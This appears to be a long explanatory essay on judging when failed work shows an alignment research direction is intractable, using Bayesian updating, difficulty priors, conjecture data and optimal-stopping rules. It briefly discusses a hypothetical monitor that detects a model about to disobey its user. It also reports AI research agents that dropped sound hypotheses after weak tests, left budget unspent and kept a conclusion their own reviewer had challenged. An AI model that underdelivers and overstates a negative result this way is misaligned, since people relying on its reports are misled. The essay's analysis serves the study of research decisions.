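# When failed effort shows that an alignment research direction is intractable

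## What does it mean to call a research direction intractable?

To call a research direction intractable is to predict that further work on it will not produce worthwhile results, even with as much effort as anyone could realistically give it. People usually make this prediction after a disappointment. For example, a foundation has funded a team for five years, or the head of a laboratory has kept a third of her staff on one question, and the work has produced a few papers but no solution. The funder or laboratory head must then decide whether to continue, change the method, shrink the project or close it, and most of the available evidence is a list of things that did not work.

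In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, began a largely unpublished programme to find foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the cause was the team's implementation, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. He moved on anyway, partly because he thought the field was working to a deadline and that very slow work should be dropped for something with a real chance of being ready in time.

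Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities, notes that a common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but that scientists know too little about whether today's systems have coherent goals, so in practice researchers work on behaviour. Progress has been uneven. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. Companies then changed how they built AI, and training on vast quantities of human text gave models a fair grasp of those values. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not yet really superhuman.

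### Problems, approaches and directions

Here, a problem is a question to be solved, stated without reference to any method. An approach is one method of trying to solve it. A research direction is a problem together with the approaches people are trying on it. Arguments about whether to give up often go wrong because one person is talking about the approach and another about the problem.

P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, is a clear example from mathematics. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that mathematicians have ruled out three lines of attack on it (relativization, natural proofs and algebrization) and that the question is still open. The essay estimates that people have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP so far, a rough figure that its author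 got from a language model.

The unit of effort is the researcher-year, which is one researcher working full time for one year. Six people working for four years and 24 people working for one year both total 24 researcher-years, but the larger team has far less time to learn from its first mistakes, and the total doesn't show this difference.

Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort is expected to solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing careers, measures it by the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It gives 8 points for all of the problem, 6 for a tenth, 4 for a hundredth, and so on down to 0 for one part in ten thousand. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. Because the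 increase is proportional, its size depends on how much effort people have already put in. The next doubling takes 24 researcher-years for the small team above and 10,000 for a field that has already put in 10,000.

80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better on this measure than broad ones, and that a motivated person can redefine a problem to get the score they want. For example, after the same five years of work, the problem looks half solved if it is "stop chatbots from giving out weapons instructions" and hopeless if it is "guarantee good behaviour from any future AI".

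The other caution concerns problems that yield value only when someone finishes them. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that proving 99 of the 100 steps of a theorem is worth far less than proving all 100, and the person at step one may have no idea whether the job needs six months or three centuries. The essay gives a simple model, which assumes that the effort required lies somewhere between x and y and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. The chance that raising total effort from a to b solves the problem is then log(b/a) / log(y/x). If the range runs from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling has a chance of log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%, as judged before the work starts. If the range spans six powers of ten, the chance is 5%. On problems like this, one should mostly expect years with nothing to show.

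A research direction is intractable, rather than just hard, when nobody expects it to yield enough to justify the work, however much effort goes into it in the time available. Rocketry up to the Moon landings took some 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years, by a rough estimate in *How hard a problem is alignment?*, and the government that paid for it found it worthwhile. Difficulty can even be a reason to invest more. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about how hard it is to prevent some catastrophe. The optimist thinks each extra worker is ten times as useful as the pessimist thinks, yet the pessimist probably wants about 10,000 times as much investment. Adding one researcher may therefore achieve little even when there is a strong case for adding a thousand, provided the thousand can be recruited before the deadline.

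A group can drop a research direction, pause it, or cut it back. Dropping it means ending the work with no plan to return. Pausing it means stopping but keeping the data and notes, ideally with a statement of what would restart the work. Cutting it back means continuing with fewer people. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) uses the phrase "scaling back", though MIRI's decision is often remembered as dropping the work. MIRI described some staff leaving, others moving to new experiments, and a third group staying to try to rescue the old lines of research. Many people there still had some hope for the theory behind those lines. The differences matter because dropping a direction is hard to reverse. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that experienced researchers hold what they learned from failed attempts as tacit knowledge. When the team scatters, that knowledge is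 lost.

Some people leave a research direction because they think it is unnecessary, not because they think it is intractable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, so there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A count of departures would include both him and people who left because they were discouraged.

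### Five explanations of one record

Soares listed three possible causes of failure. Bad measurement and bad timing are two more, and a hypothetical example shows why the list matters.

Suppose a foundation has paid six researchers for four years to build a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to act against its user's instructions. The team has built nine monitors. Each worked on the model it was built for but did little better than chance on the next one. The foundation must now decide whether to renew the funding.

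The problem may be hard. Perhaps each new model organizes its internal activity differently, and a monitor that keeps working on new models would need a theory of neural networks that is decades away. If so, another grant of this size would achieve nothing, and the money should go to protections that don't need such a monitor, unless the foundation can help bring about an effort many times larger.

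The approach may instead have been wrong, because all nine monitors looked for a single pattern in one layer of the network when the information they needed was spread over many. In that case the foundation should keep funding work on the problem, but with a different method and quite possibly different people. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post-mortem, makes a similar diagnosis of the whole field, using the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

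Perhaps the team did the work badly, training each monitor on two hundred hand-written examples and never checking whether more would help. In that case, the right decision is to run the same approach again, properly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) documented this kind of failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, many of them close to the authors' own first ideas, but rejected them using small datasets and tests too weak to detect a real effect. They also gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and one finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, but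 the logs show the unspent money and hasty tests independently of the grades.

A fourth possibility is that the team made progress but measured it badly. Half of the test cases that the team labelled as disobedience were misunderstandings, so even a perfect monitor would have scored poorly. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that a negative result might mean a flawed method or a wrong evaluation setup, and that telling which requires domain knowledge. The foundation should have the cases relabelled and the nine old monitors rescored, which takes weeks, before anyone argues about renewal.

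Last, the attempt may have come too early. In those four years models rarely acted against instructions, so the researchers had to stage the behaviour they wanted to detect, and their monitors learned to recognise the staging. *Perspectives on Negative Research Results in Pervasive Computing* (2022) lists "being ahead of time" among the ways a study can go wrong at the very start. The decision in that case is to pause the work until models misbehave often enough on their own to supply real examples.

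Nine failed monitors and 24 researcher-years are consistent with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, we also need to know the size of the training sets, the quality of the labels, and the range of methods tried. Checking the labels takes far less time than another four years of research, so it makes sense to do that first and rule out the easily checked explanations before taking on the much harder question of whether the approach or the problem is to blame. Real cases mix several causes, and a team that chose a poor method may also have tested it carelessly.

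The instructions for AI research agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describe two mistakes in judging whether a direction is intractable. The first is "pivoting after only a few failed experiments without understanding why they failed", and the second is sticking to a single class of method and producing endless studies of a futile approach. *Agon* (2026), a paper on automated research, describes an extreme case of the first, in which the system declares an idea infeasible after one negative result. People who run long projects are perhaps more prone to the second.

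### What failure is evidence of

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. It multiplies the probability each explanation had beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Say the foundation began with a 50% belief that its direction was sound, meaning that some approach in the family would solve the problem given enough work. Say also that a sound direction had a 20% chance of producing a lasting monitor within 24 researcher-years, and so an 80% chance of failing to. An unsound direction was certain to fail. After the failure, the probability that the direction is sound is

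(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

After four years of disappointing results, the foundation's estimate that the direction is sound has fallen from 50% to 44%. Suppose instead that a sound direction would have had a 90% chance of success by this point. Its chance of failure would then be 0.1 rather than 0.8, and the foundation's estimate would fall to 9%, even with the same record and starting belief. Failure counts against a direction only to the extent that we would have expected success if the direction were sound.

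Over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, according to figures cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. If one candidate in ten works against a treatable disease, a single failed trial should lower a 50% belief that the disease is treatable to about 47%, which is too small a drop to justify abandoning the field.

Poor execution, bad measurement and bad timing all weaken the evidence from a failure in the same way, by raising the chance that a sound direction would have failed anyway. If a sound direction had only a 2% chance of showing results with the two hundred hand-written examples, the foundation should still think the direction is about 49% likely to be sound. After 24 researcher-years, it has learned something about the team but almost nothing about whether the direction can work.

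The rule's weakness is that it depends on someone's judgment of how likely a sound direction was to have succeeded by now. Somebody attached to a direction can always claim, after the fact, that no one should have expected success so soon, and a critic can as easily claim that a sound idea would have succeeded already. Much of the disagreement about whether a field's record is damning comes down to this estimate, which hardly anyone writes down in advance. The resulting probability also doesn't settle whether to pursue a direction. A 9% chance may be worth funding if success would be very valuable, and a 44% chance may not be if a better direction is short of people.

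### A record of failure and a proof of impossibility

A record of failure, however long, covers only what people have tried. In one of the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data meets inputs unlike those it learned from. It tested a few signals from the model's internals, found that they did not help, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this step "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's own automated reviewer had raised the same objection, noting that a negative result on six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage, but the agent kept its conclusion.

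An impossibility proof rules out every method of a stated kind, including those no one has thought of, regardless of how many people have tried or how well. Mathematicians failed for some two thousand years to trisect an arbitrary angle with compass and unmarked straightedge, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that it cannot be done. They also failed for more than three centuries to prove Fermat's last theorem, and then Andrew Wiles proved it. In 1800, the two histories of failure would have looked much alike. Wantzel's proof applies only to those tools, and the construction becomes possible if the straightedge has two marks on it.

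*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of proofs of this kind about alignment. One line of work shows that, under realistic constraints on learning, no procedure for combining many people's preferences can meet a set of natural fairness and independence conditions all at once. The paper's own analysis concerns training that leaves every possible output with some probability, however small, and safety filters with limited computing power. Results like these are useful because their conditions are explicit, so a researcher can check whether a given system meets them and look for a design that does not.

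*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction", and offers five proofs. One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero, where a policy is a system's complete rule of behaviour. This means roughly that a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But developers don't pick policies at random. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, and people deliberately choose them all the time. Another is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. Computer scientists call such problems intractable because they believe no algorithm can solve every case quickly as the cases grow. That would rule out a fast checker for all conceivable policies, but engineers might still be able to build particular systems they can check, or check others well enough to be useful.

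## How far should years without success lower the odds?

The foundation in the monitor example lowered its belief from 50% to 44% by treating the whole grant as one trial. Updating the belief each year requires a success rate, r, the chance of a solution per researcher-year if the direction can succeed at all.

Suppose r stays the same throughout. If we cut T years into many short slices, each slice of work on a sound direction has the same small chance of bringing the solution, and the chance that every slice fails comes to e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. An unsound direction fails with certainty. Starting from a belief of p that the direction is sound, Bayes' rule gives the belief after T failed researcher-years:

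p·e^(−rT) / (p·e^(−rT) + 1 − p)

If p = 0.5 and r = 0.02, a sound direction has about a one-in-fifty chance of success each year. After 10 failed years, e^(−0.2) is 0.82, and the belief that the direction is sound is 0.82 / 1.82, or 0.45. After 100 failed years, e^(−2) is 0.135, and the belief is 0.12.

### The assumed rate carries the conclusion

In this formula r and T matter only through their product, so a rate ten times lower needs ten times as many failed years to lower the belief by the same amount. Starting from a 50% belief, a hundred failed years lower it to 45% at r = 0.002 and to less than 0.01% at r = 0.1. Lowering it to 5% takes about 147 failed years at r = 0.02 and about 1,470 at r = 0.002.

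Someone who assumes a lower success rate will believe for longer that the direction is sound, but shouldn't necessarily expect more from another year of work. After 100 failed years, someone who assumed a rate of 0.02 puts the probability that the direction is sound at 0.12, and the chance of success in the next year at about 0.24% (0.12 × 0.02). Someone who assumed a rate of 0.002 still thinks the direction is nearly as likely to be sound as not, but puts the chance of success in the next year at only 0.09%.

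In practice nobody knows r, and this uncertainty makes long failure weaker evidence against a direction. Suppose that sound directions have an average rate of 0.02, but the rates vary from one direction to the next, with many very low and a few high (an exponential distribution). The chance that a sound direction fails for 100 years is then 1/3, compared with 0.135 if every sound direction had a rate of 0.02. The probability that the direction is sound after those years is 0.25 instead of 0.12. After 1,000 failed years it is still 0.045, whereas a fixed rate of 0.02 would give about two in a billion. Early failures mostly rule out the high rates, and further failure is expected under the low rates that remain.

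*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, uses a version of this rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(N + n/v). A smaller v makes failures lower the estimate faster, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With N = 100 and 50 failures, the chance falls to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1, and to 1/105 if v is 10.

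In his example, a traveller has seen ten dry days in a strange country. If she first thought each day had an even chance of rain, she should now put the chance at 1 in 12. If she started at 1 in 50, she should now say 1 in 60, which is hardly a change. Davidson drew the same lesson about AGI, which researchers had failed to build between 1956 and 2020. In his framework, anyone who gave it less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 was relying mostly on an expectation they could have held in 1956, not on the decades of failure since.

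### When nobody knows the size of the problem

A constant success rate per researcher-year makes sense if each year has the same chance of success, however many years have already failed. Research often looks more like digging towards something at an unknown depth. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem of difficulty D yields nothing until people have spent D resources on it, and is then solved completely. The only uncertainty is the value of D.

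He proposes a test for being really ignorant of D: there should be no figure X for which we are more than 30% sure that D lies between X and 10X. Someone that ignorant can approximate their beliefs by a log-uniform distribution, the model from the previous section in which every doubling within a range has the same chance. After z failed researcher-years we know that D is larger than z, so we delete everything below z and scale up the rest. For an upper bound of y, the chance that one more year brings the solution is then roughly

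1 / (z × ln(y/z)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With bounds of 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the next year has about a 0.8% chance after 10 failed years and about a 0.002% chance after 10,000.

A 0.002% chance of success in the next year doesn't settle whether a direction is intractable, because one year adds much less to 10,000 years of work than to 10. Comparing the chance of success over each doubling of the time spent is more informative. The table gives both chances for this model, and the chance per doubling for an upper bound a hundred times higher.

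| Failed researcher-years so far | Chance that one more year succeeds | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Next doubling, upper bound of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83% | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% | 10% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0022% | 15% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0004% | 30% | 10% |

The chance of success in one more year falls about two-thousandfold down the table, while the chance of success in the next doubling rises about fivefold. Before any work starts, there are about 20 doublings between 1 and 1,000,000 years, each with a 5% chance. After 10 failed years, about 16.6 doublings remain, and they split all the probability equally, so each has a 6% chance. After 100,000 failed years, only 3.3 remain, each with a 30% chance. After 500,000, only one remains, and success in it is certain under the model.

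That certainty comes from the upper bound, which was chosen at the start. The choice mattered little then, because raising the bound from one million to 100 million only lowered the chance of success in the first doubling from 5% to under 4%. At the bottom of the table, the same change lowers the chance from 30% to 10%. The model also no longer expresses ignorance about D. After 10,000 failures it gives a 50% probability that D is between 10,000 and 100,000, which would fail Cotton-Barratt's own test. Anyone using the formula late in a long programme should ask whether they still believe the bound, since most of the optimism now comes from it.

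The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. If we instead start with a 50% chance that it has none, 10,000 years without success lower the belief in a solution from 50% to 25%. The chance of success in the next doubling of total years is then 4%, compared with 3% after the first 10 years, so allowing for impossibility keeps the chance per doubling roughly level. After 100 years without success, the belief in a solution is still 40%, whereas a fixed success rate of 0.02 per year would lower it to 12%. The belief falls less because someone whose uncertainty about the size of the problem spans six powers of ten had little reason to expect success by year 100.

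Cotton-Barratt says the flat shape is wrong in two situations. A project may include a predictable chore of 1,000 units on top of an uncertain part, so spending 500 units achieves nothing. Or people may know a slow method that will certainly work for 100,000 units and be hoping for a faster one, which puts a lump of probability at 100,000. He also concedes that people inside a project usually know more than that it hasn't succeeded yet. For example, anyone who looks at a fusion reactor can see that another $100 won't finish it today, whatever probability the formula gives.

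### The Pareto version

The upper bound can be removed. If we have no idea of the scale of a problem, our beliefs should have the same shape whether we count in days or centuries, and the distribution with this property is the Pareto distribution. After T failed years, the chance that n more years also fail is

(T / (T + n))^a,

where a, the shape parameter, sets how fast hope runs out. The next year has a chance of about a/T, close to the log-uniform result, and the next doubling always has the same chance, 1 − (1/2)^a.

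In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) applied the distribution to the time before researchers have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. One of their justifications starts from an unknown constant success rate, as in the exponential example above, where a is 1. In that case, a person who has waited a century should expect to wait about another, and 24 failed years imply an even chance of success in the next 24. With a = 0.1, that chance is only 7%.

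A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked why the difficulty of problems should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems ever had. Cotton-Barratt answered that he hadn't really been defending that distribution. In the essay, he offers no principled way to choose a, except the hope of estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. He thinks the upper bound of the log-uniform model is easier to guess than a, because it is a number of dollars or years.

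A second objection is that the formula allows success at any moment, even when the people doing the work can see that they are nowhere near it. Davidson found a related absurd result in Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest rule of this family, in which a = 1 and the first trial has a 50% chance of success. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, the rule gives a 91% chance of achieving AGI within the first decade.

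Like the log-uniform model, the Pareto version assumes that a solution exists. When a reader pressed him on this, Cotton-Barratt recommended using what we know today to estimate the probability that the task is possible, then multiplying by it. That is fine for a one-time decision, but if someone reviews a direction every year, that probability has to fall as failures accumulate, as it did in the half-impossible example above.

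### Does tractability differ much between problems?

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) argues that tractability, the yield of a doubling of effort, should be similar for most problems if each doubling has about the same chance of success however much effort came before. Kwa takes a 10% chance per doubling as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance, and he thinks humanity would do much better than that on the Riemann hypothesis or a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be nearly certain to be solved by the next doubling, and such problems are rare. He concludes that most problems worth discussing fall within a factor of 100 in tractability, whereas the 80,000 Hours scale allows for a factor of 10,000.

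On Kwa's account, someone who gives up on a direction because it is a thousand times less tractable than its rivals would be making a very unusual claim. Kwa allows that the claim could be true in three ways. Returns may depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, as when clearing a heap of rubbish takes the same effort per load until it is gone. The problem may be impossible in theory. Or nobody may have a plan of attack, which is one reason physicists don't work on teleportation.

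One commenter pointed out that the logarithmic pattern only describes ignorance, and that a little knowledge can make it fail. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet everyone could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well work. Another commenter asked whether the argument was circular. Kwa replied that he assumes a problem's tractability doesn't change much as people put more into it, which implies the conclusion.

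The most relevant exchange about failed effort concerned a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty. The essay argued that her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably above 1%, since there might be a trick. The reply was that a student who has tried every tool she knows, and can't learn new ones, could reasonably say less than 1%, because time spent without success is itself evidence of intractability. Both can be right, since 100 hours spent on one tool leave more approaches untried than 100 hours spent exhausting ten.

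Critics of a failing direction usually claim that one of Kwa's three exceptions applies. If a critic thinks a problem has only a 1% chance of being solvable, then on that view its tractability is a hundred times lower than the logarithmic pattern suggests, and the claim that tractability varies little gives no reason to correct them. Because of that claim, though, the critic has to say which exception applies.

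A direction usually contains many problems. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers dividing their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They solve 16 problems after 200 units of work, 58 after 1,000, and 81 after 2,000. Such a field yields results early and then more slowly, so if researchers have solved none of its easier problems after a long time, that is much stronger evidence of trouble than failure to prove a single theorem. Solving many problems is weaker evidence that a direction is close to success, because one remaining problem may hold nearly all the difficulty.

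### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics is the best place to test these curves, because conjectures have known dates. In December 2010 New Scientist published a forecast in which Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. A reader objected that their sample included only solved problems.

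The objection that solved problems understate how long problems take is serious. If mathematicians had proved four of ten century-old conjectures after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, the solved ones would have taken 25 years on average, but six would still be open after 100 years. The first four entries in the table of conjectures in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years to prove. Every entry has a name under "proved by", so the table leaves out conjectures that are still open.

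Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included open conjectures as well as settled ones. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and found usable dates for 144, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. The simplest distribution that fitted was exponential, with a rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that an open conjecture will be settled in the next year is the same however long it has already stood.

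Asya Bergal reached a similar result in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), a study for the research group AI Impacts. She used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method medical researchers use for survival times. It counts each open conjecture as unsolved up to its present age and then drops it from the sample, so open conjectures still contribute to the survival curve. The fitted half-life was 117 years, which means a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year.

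A constant yearly chance of success conflicts much less with the Pareto and log-uniform models, where the chance per year falls as failures mount, if we count effort instead of years. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of stated conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population, which they use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. When a workforce grows at a steady rate, the total effort on an old conjecture grows at roughly the same rate, so a constant chance per year amounts to a constant chance per doubling of effort. At 2% growth, effort doubles every 35 years, and the two fitted rates imply about a 19% to 29% chance of success per doubling. If the number of mathematicians grew at 4%, the range would be 10% to 16%.

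Kwa cites the conjecture data as support for logarithmic returns, and the data do support that view on average. But they don't show that the problems are alike, because in so small a sample the yearly rate for all 144 conjectures could come from similar problems or from a mixture of easy and hopeless ones. Hisano and Sornette tried three distributions besides the exponential, found no significant differences in fit, and kept the exponential because it was simplest.

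Fame also biases the sample. Conjectures proved within a year or two rarely get a Wikipedia entry, and Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures that took from a few years to a few decades. These omissions make problems look harder than they are. Bergal lists a bias in the other direction, since people probably remember an old conjecture more readily if someone solved it. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

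A sample of problems that weren't chosen for their fame would help, and the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems come closer to one. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that Thomas Bloom's online index listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025, where "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Some of those problems already had solutions. According to Scientific American, most of the help that AI models gave with the Erdős problems was "a kind of souped-up literature search", though in at least two cases a model built a valid proof of something that nobody had proved before. A problem in an index like this can therefore look like decades of failure when someone solved it long ago.

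Lists of AI successes reintroduce the old bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 records of named open problems in papers that used AI substantially, of which 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved. A language model assigned those labels from the papers' own descriptions, and mathematicians who got nowhere mostly didn't write a paper, so the share of successes isn't a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by fixing a list of open problems in advance. But its compiler chose the problems that looked hardest and most interesting, so the rate at which they are solved will probably be lower than the rate for ordinary open problems.

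If AI has raised the yearly chance of a proof, the older rates, which come from data up to 2012 and 2020, are already too low for mathematics, and a century of failure with the old tools is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson uses the conjecture figure as one of four sources for his first-trial probability, and says it has the best data of the four but the least relevance to AGI. Alignment directions may be even less like conjectures than AGI is, since a conjecture at least has an agreed statement and an agreed test for a proof. If the foundation still used the rate of one in 170 a year, its four calendar years without success would lower its belief from 50% to 49.4%.

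## When does it pay to stop?

Whether to keep paying for a direction depends on what the work costs and what a solution would be worth, as well as on the belief that the direction is sound. Let c be the cost of a researcher-year and V the value of a solution, in the same units, and suppose a single team does all the work. If the team gives the direction a probability p of being sound, one more researcher-year brings the solution with a chance of about p × r, where r is the success rate. That year is worth prV on average and costs c, so the team should stop when its belief falls to

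p* = c / (rV).

It only has to look one year ahead, because every failed year lowers the belief. If the next year isn't worth its cost, no later year will be either. Putting this threshold into the belief formula from the previous section gives the number of failed researcher-years before the team stops:

T* = (1/r) × ln[ p/(1 − p) × (rV/c − 1) ].

Suppose p = 0.5, r = 0.02 and c = 1, so V is measured in researcher-years. If V is 1,000, the threshold is 5%, and the team reaches it after about 147 years of failure. If V is 10,000, the threshold is 0.5%, which takes about 265 years. Multiplying V by ten less than doubles the time to reach the threshold, because every 115 years of failure cuts the odds that the direction is sound by a factor of ten.

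With r = 0.002 and V = 10,000, the threshold is again 5%, but the team now takes about 1,470 failed years to reach it. That is over five times as long as a team with r = 0.02 and the same stakes would persist, even though the first year of work returns only 10 units for each unit spent, compared with 100. The team persists longer because each failed year is weaker evidence that the direction is intractable. As r falls further, the time before stopping peaks at nearly 2,800 years when r is about 0.0005, then falls to zero at r = 0.0002, where the threshold is 50% and a team that starts at 50% has no reason to begin.

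Even a team that follows the rule perfectly will sometimes abandon a direction that would have worked. At a 5% threshold, one in twenty of the directions it drops would have worked.

The stakes have a weak effect only when r is known. The table shows the same one-year test applied to two of the other models from the previous section.

| Belief at the start | Years before stopping, V = 1,000 | Years before stopping, V = 10,000 |
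|---|---|---|
| 50% sound, r fixed at 0.02 | 147 | 265 |
| 50% sound, r unknown, averaging 0.02 | 150 | 630 |
| Certainly soluble, difficulty log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000 | 110 | 1,550 |

In the bottom row, multiplying the stakes by ten makes it worth continuing for fourteen times as long. When r or the size of the problem is unknown, the yearly chance of success falls much more slowly late in the work, so a higher value keeps the next year worthwhile for far longer. People who disagree about whether enormous stakes justify persistence may agree about the stakes and disagree only about which row applies.

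### When the team has something else to do

The cost c should include what the researchers could achieve elsewhere. If other work would bring a net 3 units a year, c in the 147-year example rises to 4 per researcher-year. The threshold then rises to 20%, and the team should leave after about 69 failed years.

Often the alternative is another uncertain direction. For that case the statistician John Gittins found an exact rule in the 1970s, which gives each option a score, now called its Gittins index. Imagine that you can either work on a project or collect a guaranteed wage, and that you may quit the project for the wage whenever you like. The project's index is the wage at which you don't mind which you do first. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, writes it as

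G = the largest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping).

Here "discounted" means later rewards and later periods count for less. According to the theorem, always working on the option with the highest index gives the best total. Each index depends only on its own option, so a funder with fifty directions can score them one at a time.

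In Weber's example, a doctor has two drugs whose success rates are unknown. The first has cured 2 patients and failed 3, and its estimated success rate is 43%. The second has cured 6 and failed 7, and its estimate is 47%. If a success in each period is worth 0.9 times as much as one in the period before, the first drug has an index of 0.5163 and the second 0.5156, so the doctor should try the first drug next, despite its lower estimate. Because it has been tried less, its true success rate is more likely to be well above the estimate, and the doctor can keep using it if it turns out well.

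Research directions in the simple model have no such bonus, because a solved direction needs no more work and a failed year only makes a direction look worse. The index is then prV − c, the net return on the next year. Suppose direction A has p = 0.5 and r = 0.02, direction B has p = 0.2 and r = 0.04, and a solution to either is worth 1,000. Their indices are 9 and 7, so the team starts with A. After 20 failed years, its belief in A has dropped to 40% and the indices are equal, so the team should start giving B some of its time. That 40% is still far above the 5% at which A stops being worth working on at all.

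The theorem assumes that the team works on one project at a time, that success in one project doesn't change the value of another, that idle projects don't change, and that there is no end date. Scully and Terenin (2025) acknowledge in *The Gittins Index* that the index solves only a limited set of problems exactly, but show that rules based on it often do well on other problems.

### Several ways to win one prize

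If the directions are rival ways of reaching the same goal, solving one makes the others pointless, so the value of one depends on what happens to the others. Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his example, a research department can develop two technologies for making the same product, but will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7.

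Even so, the department should develop omega first, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department can skip alpha, whereas success with alpha saves only the cost of developing omega, which would probably fail.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price, which is the value of a prize already in hand at which investigating that option is no longer worth the cost. In this example, it is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Under the rule, the department investigates the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once its best result so far beats the reservation price of every remaining option. The reservation price doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because the department can always walk away from them. Scully and Terenin treat the reservation price as the Gittins index of an option that reveals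 its value in a single step.

When every option offers the same prize and either succeeds or fails, the rule is to try the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A searcher who hasn't yet succeeded gives up only when, for every untried option, the chance of success multiplied by the prize is less than the cost. Past failures don't affect this calculation because Weitzman assumes that the options are independent. If the foundation's monitors were independent, nine failures would be no evidence about a tenth. Real approaches to one problem usually share assumptions, so the failure of one is evidence about the others. Weitzman said he had no simple rule for that case, though he thought it plausible that one should favour an option whose result is informative about many others.

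He also left out research that a funder pays for as it proceeds and can cancel halfway, a case he and a co-author addressed two years later.

### Paying for research in stages

In Roberts and Weitzman (1981), *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, a project passes through a series of stages. Each stage costs money and reveals something about the final benefit, which arrives only if the project is completed. The funder can cancel at any point.

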